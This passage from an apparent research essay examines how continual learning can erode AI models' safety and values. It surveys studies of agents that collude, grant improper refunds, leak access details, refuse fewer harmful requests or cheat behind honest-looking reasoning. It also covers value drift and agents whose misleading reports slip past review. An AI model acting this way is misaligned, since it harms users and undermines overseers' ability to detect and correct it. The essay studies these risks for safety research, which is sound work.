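Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Alignment Tipping Process*. They call the process self-evolution, but only the history in the prompt changes between rounds. They first trained Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on maths problems. The model lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, while a correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On a hard problem, using the tool therefore gave a higher expected score if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

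The model then worked through easy problems, where it rarely needed the tool. After five rounds, the version trained with GRPO used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The version without GRPO fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so the extra training had become a disadvantage. The history was accurate, but it came from problems unlike the hard ones.

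Tool use is more a habit than a value. A second experiment came closer to values by letting eight agents trained not to collude choose whether to do so. Early successes encouraged others to join in when two or four colluders were enough to succeed, but early failures discouraged them when six or eight were needed. In a third experiment, on bargaining, the trained model kept to its assigned role much better than the untrained one, so experience does not always override training.

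Notes can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent's safety was stable until the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety scores had collapsed by round 60.

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) try to trace individual failures to particular changes in an agent's files. They pair each agent that can edit its instructions, memory or tools with an identical one that can't, then give both the same later tasks. In one example, an agent learns from feedback to provide fuller information, then discloses access details in a later task that doesn't require them. The agents that edited their files usually completed more tasks, but they also had safety failures that the paired agents avoided. The researchers searched for tasks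 that would produce such failures, so their results show that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

### What weight updates add

None of these studies put the same experiences into one agent's notes and another's weights, so we can't simply subtract one effect from the other. Notes alone can have a large effect. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of RedCode-Gen requests without notes, but only 54.4% when its notes contained strategies from its earlier coding work.

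The clearest difference between notes and weight updates is that weight updates are more permanent. A developer can delete notes, but a tendency trained into the weights can affect any task, including those for which the agent would never have retrieved the notes. The next round of training also starts from the changed weights, so the model that writes the new training data may already be less cautious.

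### Why on-policy training changes a model less

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning weakened safety more than reinforcement learning did, perhaps because it makes a model forget more of what it learned earlier. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested unrelated abilities such as programming and general knowledge. These abilities barely changed as the model improved at its new task through reinforcement learning, but they declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after the maths training.

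The researchers found that forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs had moved, measured as the KL divergence between the original and trained models on inputs from the new task. A curve using only this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in an image network small enough to train many times. In the image network, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well.

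A small example shows why on-policy training tends to move a model less. Suppose a model gives the correct answer A with probability 0.3, the equally correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If it trains on its own correct answers, it moves towards giving A 75% of the time and B 25%, which keeps their original proportions. Among all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original:

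*D*(new‖old) = ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats.

Suppose a human-written dataset always uses B. Supervised fine-tuning on it moves the model towards B alone, which is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats away, even though the answers are no more accurate.

Penalising wrong answers doesn't explain the advantage of reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found similar results when they removed the penalties and trained only on the model's own correct answers. In the image network, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers used the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs.

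This could also explain the result from Absolute Zero. The supervised copy imitated solutions that the model had written during self-training, many of them after the model had moved away from its starting point. But Shao and colleagues don't report the KL divergence in that comparison, and reinforcement learning still made the model less safe.

On-policy training can have a similar advantage without a reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used on-policy context distillation, giving the teacher an expert's example for each task as context. In a tool-use test, the teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples. The trained student could end up closer to the original model than the teacher was, or further from it.

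They then taught one 7-billion-parameter model to use tools, answer science questions and reason about medical cases, in that order. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began. Their method let the model keep its earlier skills as it learned new ones, though with some forgetting.

The method had trouble making large changes, such as teaching a model that answers directly to reason at length first. It might also have trouble consolidating a major change in concepts, though the researchers didn't test this. The teacher's weights were a running average of the student's, so over many rounds the teacher would drift along with the student instead of providing a fixed reference point.

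### Does a small KL divergence mean a small change in values?

Both of these studies measured forgetting with tests of knowledge and skill. A model could pass them all and still favour different outcomes.

KL divergence is an average over inputs, so it can stay small even when behavior changes a lot in rare situations. Suppose a model used to refuse a dangerous request 95% of the time and now refuses it 10% of the time. The divergence on that request is about 2 nats. If such requests are one input in a thousand and nothing else has changed, the average is 0.002 nats. If the developer measures the divergence only on coding tasks, it could be zero.

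A large divergence can also be harmless. A model that switches from English to Spanish changes nearly every token it writes, but it may give the same advice.

Small changes can add up over many rounds. Suppose each round of training lowers the log-odds of refusing a request by 0.5. The refusal rate falls from 95% to 92% after the first round and to 11% after the tenth. The divergence between consecutive rounds never exceeds about 0.03 nats, but the divergence between the original model and the final one is about 1.9 nats. Limiting the divergence from the original model could catch this drift, which a limit on the change in each round would allow.

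Staying close to the original can also make a problem harder to see. In Golechha and colleagues' study, for example, the models that cheated gave reasoning that looked honest.

KL divergence is more useful when developers measure it on inputs that reveal the model's values. On any one input, the probability of an answer can't change by more than √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. For the agent in Herd's example, suitable inputs would include requests to delete another agent's files or to estimate how many people a power cut would affect.

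But if a developer wants the agent's wider meaning of "people" to take hold, its answers should change on exactly these inputs. The divergence can't show whether they changed in the right way, because a model that starts protecting AI systems could be as far from the original as one that stops protecting human beings.

### Restoring what training has weakened

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, proposed a way to recover abilities that a model loses in supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model answers general-purpose prompts, and a copy of the model saved before the fine-tuning acts as its teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues compared this method with their own and found that the Thinking Machines method restored only some of the lost abilities.

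The same method might restore lost values if the prompts bring them out. But the checkpoint has the old concepts as well as the old values. If a prompt asks how many people a power cut would harm, the checkpoint will teach the student to care about those people, but also to count only human beings. The developer could use only prompts for which both meanings of "people" give the same answer. This would protect more of the discovery, but the checkpoint would give no guidance on how to treat AI systems.

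Shao and colleagues tried a different repair on the 7B Absolute Zero model. They trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers to prefer the safe one in each pair. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, so it regained 13 of the 18 safe answers it had lost.

Developers could make this kind of repair routine. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training before each daily release, and cites Jackson and others (2026) for a similar protocol. The essay's concern is that a model that learns on the job adapts to whatever its work rewards, much as people who work in sales may become more manipulative over time. Developers can avoid such incentives in the tasks they choose before release, but they have less control over what users ask for afterwards.

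It is unclear whether regular repairs would keep up with the damage. If each round of self-training lowers safety by 4.5 points, as it did for the 7B model, and each repair recovers 72% of everything lost so far, the remaining loss levels off at about 1.7 points. If each repair instead recovers a fixed 3.25 points, the loss grows by 1.25 points per round and reaches 12.5 after ten rounds. Shao and colleagues' single repair fits both patterns. Character training may also miss values that its examples don't cover.

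### Limiting the updates

The continual-learning essay favours bounded updates, which limit how far a model can move from the version its developers tested. It also favours storing what the model learns as text, which people and monitoring software can read. They might notice a worrying change in the model's goals, such as one caused by value systematisation, and delete the text before it causes harm. One drawback is that an agent could copy the text and start new agents with the same goals.

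People may read an agent's notes and still miss the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each note was harmless on its own, so someone checking them one at a time might find nothing to delete. Telling the agent how to treat its notes helps somewhat. When Shao and colleagues instructed Qwen3-Coder-480B to use its notes only as a reference, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the 99.4% it had without notes.

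Monitoring the agent's reasoning may be more informative than reading its notes, because the reasoning shows how the agent applies the notes. Das and colleagues found that monitoring the reasoning could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. There might be less to monitor after a weight update, since a trained model can act on a belief without citing a note.

### Testing after every update

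Shao and colleagues recommend testing every change an agent makes to itself before the change is deployed, and keeping a safe version to return to. These tests should compare the model with the original as well as with the previous version. A test with 400 requests has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a loss of one point per round would be hard to detect by comparing consecutive versions, but a total loss of ten points would be detectable by comparing the model with the original.

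Repeated testing is expensive, and agents with long memories make it harder. According to the continual-learning essay, an agent's notes after months of work reflect a long chain of events that developers can't easily recreate in a test. Companies might test the agent only without its memories and hope the results still apply.

Bakman and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural tests of a model can't certify what it will be like after its weights change. For example, suppose a model refuses harmful requests with probability 1/(1 + e^−*s*), where *s* = 3 + *ab*, and *a* and *b* are two of its weights. In models X and Y, *a* is 0, so *s* is 3 and both refuse 95% of the time. But *b* is 0 in X and −10 in Y. No test of their answers can tell them apart, because *b* has no effect until an update changes *a*.

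Now suppose training on coding tasks raises *a* to 0.5 in both models, which had behaved identically until then. Model X still refuses 95% of harmful requests, but *s* falls to −2 in model Y, which now refuses only 12%.

Jose and Stastny's experiment is a less artificial example, since their model's stated view of reward hacking didn't predict how the model would change when it learned to hack.

A developer can update a copy of the model and test that copy before release instead of relying on the old test. The new result applies only until the next update, which might come five hours later with a cycle like Cursor's.

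## Does the gradualist argument hold when the shift comes first and the training second?

In the gradualist argument, a gradient update follows each small change in a model's concepts and adjusts the model's values before the next change. Consolidation reverses this order. When Herd's agent concludes that "people" includes some AI systems, its weights stay fixed for the rest of the task, so it has to decide without further training what its rule about helping people now requires. It may then ask another agent's permission before deleting files, and everything it writes afterwards can depend on that choice. Training starts only after the task ends, and the agent's text is the training data.

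The first update therefore acts on a value that the model has already translated. Training can reinforce the translation, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on the method and the source of the training target.

### The four conditions in each training method

The table applies the four conditions of the gradualist argument to the three methods of consolidation. The verdicts are editorial judgements based on how each method works.

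| Condition | Context distillation | Self-taught loops | Agent reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change in concepts is small | No. The teacher has already made the whole shift. | Partly. A round may change little, but one kept solution can contain a complete shift. | Partly. Limits on each update don't limit how far concepts move within one long attempt. |
| Corrections to values alternate with the changes | No. Nothing tests the teacher's values between the discovery and the copying. | Partly. A test follows every attempt, but it tests the answer. | Partly. Rewards follow each batch in training, but a discovery made after release may wait months. |
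| Corrections come from outside the model | Usually not. The target is the model's own output, though its context may include outside feedback. | For answers, yes, if the loop uses known answers or a checker. With majority voting, no. | Partly. Tests and users are outside the model, but a model that grades itself is not. |
| Credit passes through the valued concept | No. The student copies the teacher's outputs whether or not they led to a good result. | Rarely. The answer to a maths problem seldom depends on who counts as a person. | Sometimes. Success may depend on the concept, but the reward often covers every token equally. |

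Small weight updates don't satisfy the first condition by themselves. In distillation, each update moves the student only slightly, but all of them move it towards a teacher that has already shifted, so if that target is wrong, many small updates bring the student to the same wrong place as one large update.

Agent reinforcement learning fits Turner's account most closely, because success in a task can depend on the valued concept. Suppose developers reward an agent for keeping patients safe while it manages a hospital's power supply. The agent's concept of people guides its successful actions, so the reward strengthens that concept's influence. But an agent whose concept of people also included AI systems would protect the patients just as well and earn the same reward. Training can correct which concept the agent uses only through tasks where the two concepts lead to different actions,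 and someone has to decide which action to reward.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) suggests another way to compare training methods. It defines optimization slack as the room that an inner learning process (here, the model's reasoning) has before an outer process (here, training) corrects it. The essay proposes measuring slack by the amount of unsupervised computation between rewarded actions. By that measure, an agent that writes 131,000 tokens and then receives one score has a lot of slack, and a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information about the whole run. Distillation supplies no score, so the slack lasts until a later stage of training or a person tests the result.

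A commenter on the essay doubts that measuring slack would settle the dispute. Optimists already think there is little slack, while pessimists would still ask whether people can and will use the chance to correct the model.

### Three training targets after a jump

The rotating-concept example can show what training does after a sudden shift. In it, φ is the agent's concept of a diamond and *w* is what the agent values. The agent's score for a diamond is *w*·φ, which should be 1. If a discovery in the agent's notes turns φ by 90 degrees while *w* stays fixed, the score falls to 0.

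Suppose a developer uses context distillation. The student doesn't have the notes, so its concept hasn't shifted and it still gives the diamond the correct score of 1. The teacher has the notes and gives it 0. The squared error between them starts at (1 − 0)² = 1, and training reduces it until the student also gives 0. The loss is then zero, which normally means that training has worked, but the student has replaced its correct score with the teacher's mistaken one.

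Now suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning with a checker that tests only whether a program runs. The notes stay in the context, so the score starts at 0. The reward doesn't depend on the score, so updates to the score cancel out on average and it stays at 0, though chance correlations could still move it, just as they can reinforce a stray remark in a successful run.

An outside judge who says that the diamond is still worth 1 corrects the mistake. The error is again 1, but reducing it now changes *w* until the score returns to 1. By then, the agent has already acted on the wrong score, and text it wrote in the meantime may be in a dataset.

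| Training target | Score before training | Score after training | Remaining mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shifted model's own score (0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A task checker that ignores the score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An outside judgement (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A developer might also mix a few outside judgements with a large amount of the agent's own text. If a share *s* of the examples has the target 1 and the rest have the target 0, the average squared error for a score *u* is

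*s*(*u* − 1)² + (1 − *s*)*u*²,

which is lowest at *u* = *s*. If outside judgements make up 1% of the examples, the score settles at 0.01. Giving each of them 99 times as much weight would raise it only to 0.5. A real network could also fit both kinds of example, by giving 1 when a question resembles the judge's and 0 during ordinary tasks. That would be another half-consolidated concept.

### Do preferences reach further than abilities?

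Pope and Beren Millidge think alignment will generalise further than abilities. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) summarises their main point in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, though he leans towards the opposite view. People usually find it much easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is against making one. So if people can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences can cover things nobody can do yet. An AI that is unsure can ask a person or act conservatively.

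If this is right, a model may already have the preference it needs when it makes a discovery. For example, an agent that accidentally discovers how to make a dangerous virus doesn't need new values to see that it shouldn't make one.

The argument works less well for a change in concepts. A super-plague would be new, but we can describe it with old concepts such as disease and death, and our preferences about those are clear. But most people have no settled view on whether restarting a server could harm someone who runs on it, so once that question comes up, the agent can't simply look up what people prefer.

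A commenter on Byrnes's review argues that language models have a lot to guide them in such cases, because they are trained on millions of personal stories, court decisions and works of philosophy, and some are also trained on an explicit specification of how they should behave. A model might therefore extend a concept much as a thoughtful person would. This seems more likely for "people" than for a concept nobody has discussed, since writers have argued for centuries about who counts as a person. But those writers disagree, so the model would still have to choose among their conclusions.

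Asking people would supply the outside judgement before training instead of after it. Byrnes describes how people and AI systems could do this while making discoveries together. Each time they find a new way of thinking about something, the people can clarify what they want in light of it. He thinks many optimists have this arrangement in mind, because it is how people have used language models so far. He expects it to end once AI systems can keep making discoveries without help.

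Consolidation requires less supervision than this. Someone has to review the agent's new concepts before its text becomes training data, but nobody has to approve each step of its reasoning. The reviewer still has to find those concepts, and the agent might mention its wider meaning of "people" only once in 131,000 tokens, then end with a report that "no people were affected".

### Can a model's current values protect themselves?

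Another defence of the gradualist argument is that learners don't absorb everything they experience. People interpret events in light of the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Someone who notices that a sales job is making them pushy may decide to be less pushy. Before a developer trains on an AI's transcripts, the AI could similarly compare them with its existing character and reject those that conflict.

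Filtering should help when the model's behaviour has drifted but its concepts haven't changed. If the agent has started to flatter users, for instance, a model that values honesty can recognise the flattery. But a shift in concepts can affect the filter too. In the diamond example, a judge with the agent's notes would also give the diamond 0 and find nothing wrong with the transcript.

A developer could use the original model without the notes as a second judge. It would give the diamond a score of 1, and its disagreement with the first judge would show where the discovery had changed a value. But it would also reject improvements, because it still has the old concept. It is therefore better for finding cases for people to examine than for deciding them.

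Turner expects his agent to guard its own values, but after a shift the agent would guard its new understanding of them. If it knows that a developer will train on its transcripts, it may also be able to influence the next model's values.

This could favour values that spread well over values that people want. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Alex Mallen's argument that values that lead an AI to seek long-term influence are especially likely to reach later copies of it, because they give the AI a reason to pass them on. Mallen considers most such values dangerous. The essay describes an early case of AI characters spreading through people, in which some chatbot personas encourage users to share prompts that bring out the same persona elsewhere.

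### Beliefs that change what a value requires

Herd argues that a new belief can change how a value applies even if the value stays the same. Some children become vegetarian when they learn that people kill animals to make meat. Others discover that lying can get them what they want. In both cases, children may start to behave quite differently even though their basic goals haven't changed.

Herd adds that we wouldn't bother to remember a conclusion that made no difference to how we act. If agents choose what to save in the same way, their notes will contain an unusually large share of conclusions that affect behaviour. Most of these will only help the agent do its job. He thinks it would be hard to block the few that change its values without also blocking useful learning.

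Herd counts fine-tuning as a kind of memory, alongside managing the context and retrieving stored text. Weight updates therefore have a different purpose than in the gradualist argument. The developer updates the weights to record what the agent concluded, so the update succeeds if the model remembers the conclusion, even if the conclusion has distorted one of the model's values.

His evidence that such changes already happen is thin. He mentions reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and of groups of chatbots that made radical statements in long conversations with one another. He calls these signals noisy and hasn't tried to reproduce them. The reports also concern what models say in context, so they don't show what would happen after training.

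A single conclusion could affect many values at once through value systematisation, in which a few simple principles replace many separate preferences. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who defined the term, gives the example of a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, explaining most of those intuitions by the principle of increasing welfare. Like a good theory in physics, the principle also covers cases where the old intuitions were unclear.

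*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* applies this idea to agents that remember their own conclusions. It expects them to reflect on their goals partly because planning requires it. An agent that works out how to reach a goal will sometimes ask whether a smaller goal along the way is worth pursuing, and it may go on to question its main goals. The essay says that several other researchers disagree. It also describes more specific triggers:

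- An agent may notice that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, and rank one above the other.
- Developers may ask for reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that the model will examine its core values and endorse them.
- An agent may face situations in which people's preferences are unclear.
- An ontology shift may change what a value seems to be about.

The essay's example of an ontology shift is the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit concluded that being the same person over time is nothing more than psychological continuity. If so, there is no sharp boundary between your future self and other people. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about your own future welfare while being indifferent to theirs. A change in his concept of a person led him, in a few steps, to a conclusion about what people should value.

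The essay then describes a hypothetical language model that values the welfare of conscious beings but comes to believe that consciousness, as people ordinarily understand it, doesn't exist. The model might keep valuing the ordinary concept, value something else instead, or decide that nothing matters. This is a true ontological crisis, and the discovery doesn't determine which option the model will choose. If the model makes that choice in context, consolidation can make it permanent. If copies of the model share memory or weights, one copy's choice could also spread to many others.

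The essay expresses the hope that thorough character training would stop reflection from overriding a model's good motives. It also suggests that continual learning could let developers retrain an agent soon after it misjudged a new situation. This faster correction would help restore the gradualist argument's second condition. But the essay notes that methods for quickly teaching new abilities may not work as well for teaching values.

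Fast retraining also depends on someone noticing the mistake. A principle such as "reduce suffering" agrees with ordinary kindness in almost every case a developer is likely to test. According to the essay, an extreme version could justify mass murder as a way to end all suffering. A model could adopt that version and still pass thousands of everyday tests.

### Many shifts in a row

The examples so far involve one shift, but a model that trains on its own discoveries could go through many. Byrnes bases his case for pessimism on this possibility. He divides intellectual progress into three parts: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month can do all three, and they come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data.

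Selection can rely on outside evidence, such as an experiment or a computer-checked proof, or on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together and make sense. People used discernment to build most of mathematics, long before computers could check proofs, and their discernment improved as they went. Byrnes thinks it is essential in fields such as law, philosophy and military strategy, where no checker exists.

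Byrnes combines this loop with Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects beliefs more reliably than values. He expects abilities to keep improving across large changes, while values may not. The AI itself causes these changes, since each discovery gives it new options and concepts.

He doubts that evolution is a close comparison for AI training, so he offers a story instead. A minor god called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them drives such as hunger, pain and a taste for sugar, which work well when she tests them in the Africa of that time. She leaves, and returns in 2025 to find people using birth control, taking drugs to reduce the hunger she designed, and exploring video games instead of their surroundings. Their drives are the same, but knowledge and technology have changed what satisfies them.

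Byrnes says that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace would reply that Ev should be fairly pleased, since people haven't died out and most still want children. He answers that this depends on exactly what Ev wanted, which the story leaves open. His point is that she would be surprised, and that AI developers might be too.

Ev's 100,000-year absence matters a great deal, because Cursor can retrain and test its model every five hours. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a difference. He is less confident in testing before release, because an AI that learns without limit may later have ideas that no tester anticipated. He compares such testing to predicting from someone's current behavior how their values will change over decades.

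A model is less likely to keep its values through many shifts than through one. Suppose it has a 95% chance of translating its values well at each shift, and a bad translation stays in the weights once trained in. The chance that all 20 of 20 translations are good is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If outside review catches and repairs four in five of the bad ones, the chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. These numbers are made up, and the calculation treats the shifts as independent, but one bad translation could make the next more likely, or a later discovery could lead the model to correct an earlier mistake.

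Byrnes considers the reply that good motives will persist. An AI designing proteins, for example, might use its creativity only on proteins and never rethink its own goals. Soares doubts this because he thinks making discoveries requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it is and what it wants. Byrnes isn't sure Soares is right. He says the outcome may depend on how the AI learns, and he considers it neither safe by default nor hopeless.

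Another reply is that developers can do better than Ev, who could only install drives. Developers might find a concept inside the AI and make it an explicit goal. Byrnes thinks this might work, but the goal would have to survive "wave after wave of ontological crises" without correction. Such a goal also seems especially vulnerable to an ontology shift, because it depends on what happens to the concept it is tied to.

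### Do current models have this loop?

In 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not have the full loop to any significant degree. They could judge ideas, but the results accumulated only within a context window or when developers trained a model. He acknowledged that this might soon change. Consolidation is one way to carry results forward, because it lets a later model start from what an earlier one worked out.

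Several systems now have some or all of the loop's three parts. Absolute Zero has all three, but only for tasks that a program can check. Cursor's model learns from continual use, though people design the rewards and tests. Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights, but nothing accumulated from one session to the next.

Byrnes remains sceptical about language models. His *My AGI safety research* (December 2026) still describes the brain's learning algorithm as different from theirs and more powerful. He gives a reason in the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), where he predicts that a model trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context, couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

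He reasons that the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and a model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up these concepts each time it produces a token. Since its weights don't change, it has to start again for the next token. A person's brain changes over weeks of studying the same books, so a sentence that once looked like nonsense starts to make sense.

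A commenter replies that a model can write an explanation and read it back, so its reasoning isn't limited to one pass through the layers. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that it finds useful. Byrnes answers that these notes only add to the textbook, and that the model must still understand them in a single pass. Nobody had run the experiment, so both views are predictions. AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures, which makes an early limit on their mathematical reasoning less likely. However, a proof doesn't show whether the model needed new concepts to find it.

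Another commenter proposes a form of consolidation in which the model learns something in context, is trained on the result, and repeats the process. Byrnes accepts that this would count as continual learning in his sense if it worked. But in another comment on the same post, he says that language models left to themselves couldn't come up with useful new concepts and get them into their own weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes him as saying he believes open-ended learning is impossible for language models. If he is wrong, he would expect such learning to require constant weight updates.

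His argument therefore applies to language models only if this scepticism is mistaken. If language models can't keep inventing new fields of thought, they may face occasional ontology shifts but not the endless series he describes. If they can, he expects the discoveries to enter the weights, which would happen through consolidation.

Others disagree about how close this is. *Transformer* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, also thinks learning through weight updates may be closer than people assume. HunterJay argues in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. If so, companies could leave many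 discoveries in notes, where people can still delete them.

### What if the model's own translation is a good one?

A model might translate its values well without correction. The child who becomes vegetarian may understand kindness to animals better than before, and a parent who "corrects" the child could make things worse. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* accepts that value systematisation will often be desirable and some ontology shifts are necessary for a more accurate view of the world.

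Suppose the agent in the diamond example discovered that the object is glass. The right score is now 0, so distilling the agent's own score stores a correct answer. An outside judge who insists on 1 would bring the old mistake back. Feedback from outside the model helps only if the judge understands what the model has discovered.

But distillation drives the loss to zero whether the object is glass or a diamond, so a successful training run gives no evidence about which translation was right. The result can be trusted only as far as the model's judgement when it made the shift. The gradualist argument was supposed to give a reason to trust a model's values as its concepts changed, but it gives none when the shift comes before the training.

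Byrnes discusses one way to accept this uncertainty, though he calls it a cop-out. People don't know what the next generation will value, but they are generally happy to leave the future to it. Developers could similarly give AI systems social and moral drives that resemble human ones, then accept whatever those systems come to want after learning and reflection. He doesn't think current training produces such drives by default. To accept the outcome in advance, developers would also need good reason to trust the drives, which is hard to get when nobody has seen the model's values under a major shift.

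Developers could gather some evidence by testing shifts whose consequences people already understand. For example, they could give a model a rule that protects "fish" in order to preserve ocean life, let it learn that whales are mammals, and see whether it still protects whales. They could repeat this with many rules and check whether the model's choices serve each rule's purpose. Good results would be a reason to trust its translations in similar cases.

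They would say less about "people", because people disagree about whether an AI system could be one. A developer who trains on the agent's conclusion takes a side, even if they only meant to teach the model to free disk space. Leaving the conclusion in the notes would make the agent rely on its notes for longer, but the developer could still change the decision by editing a file.
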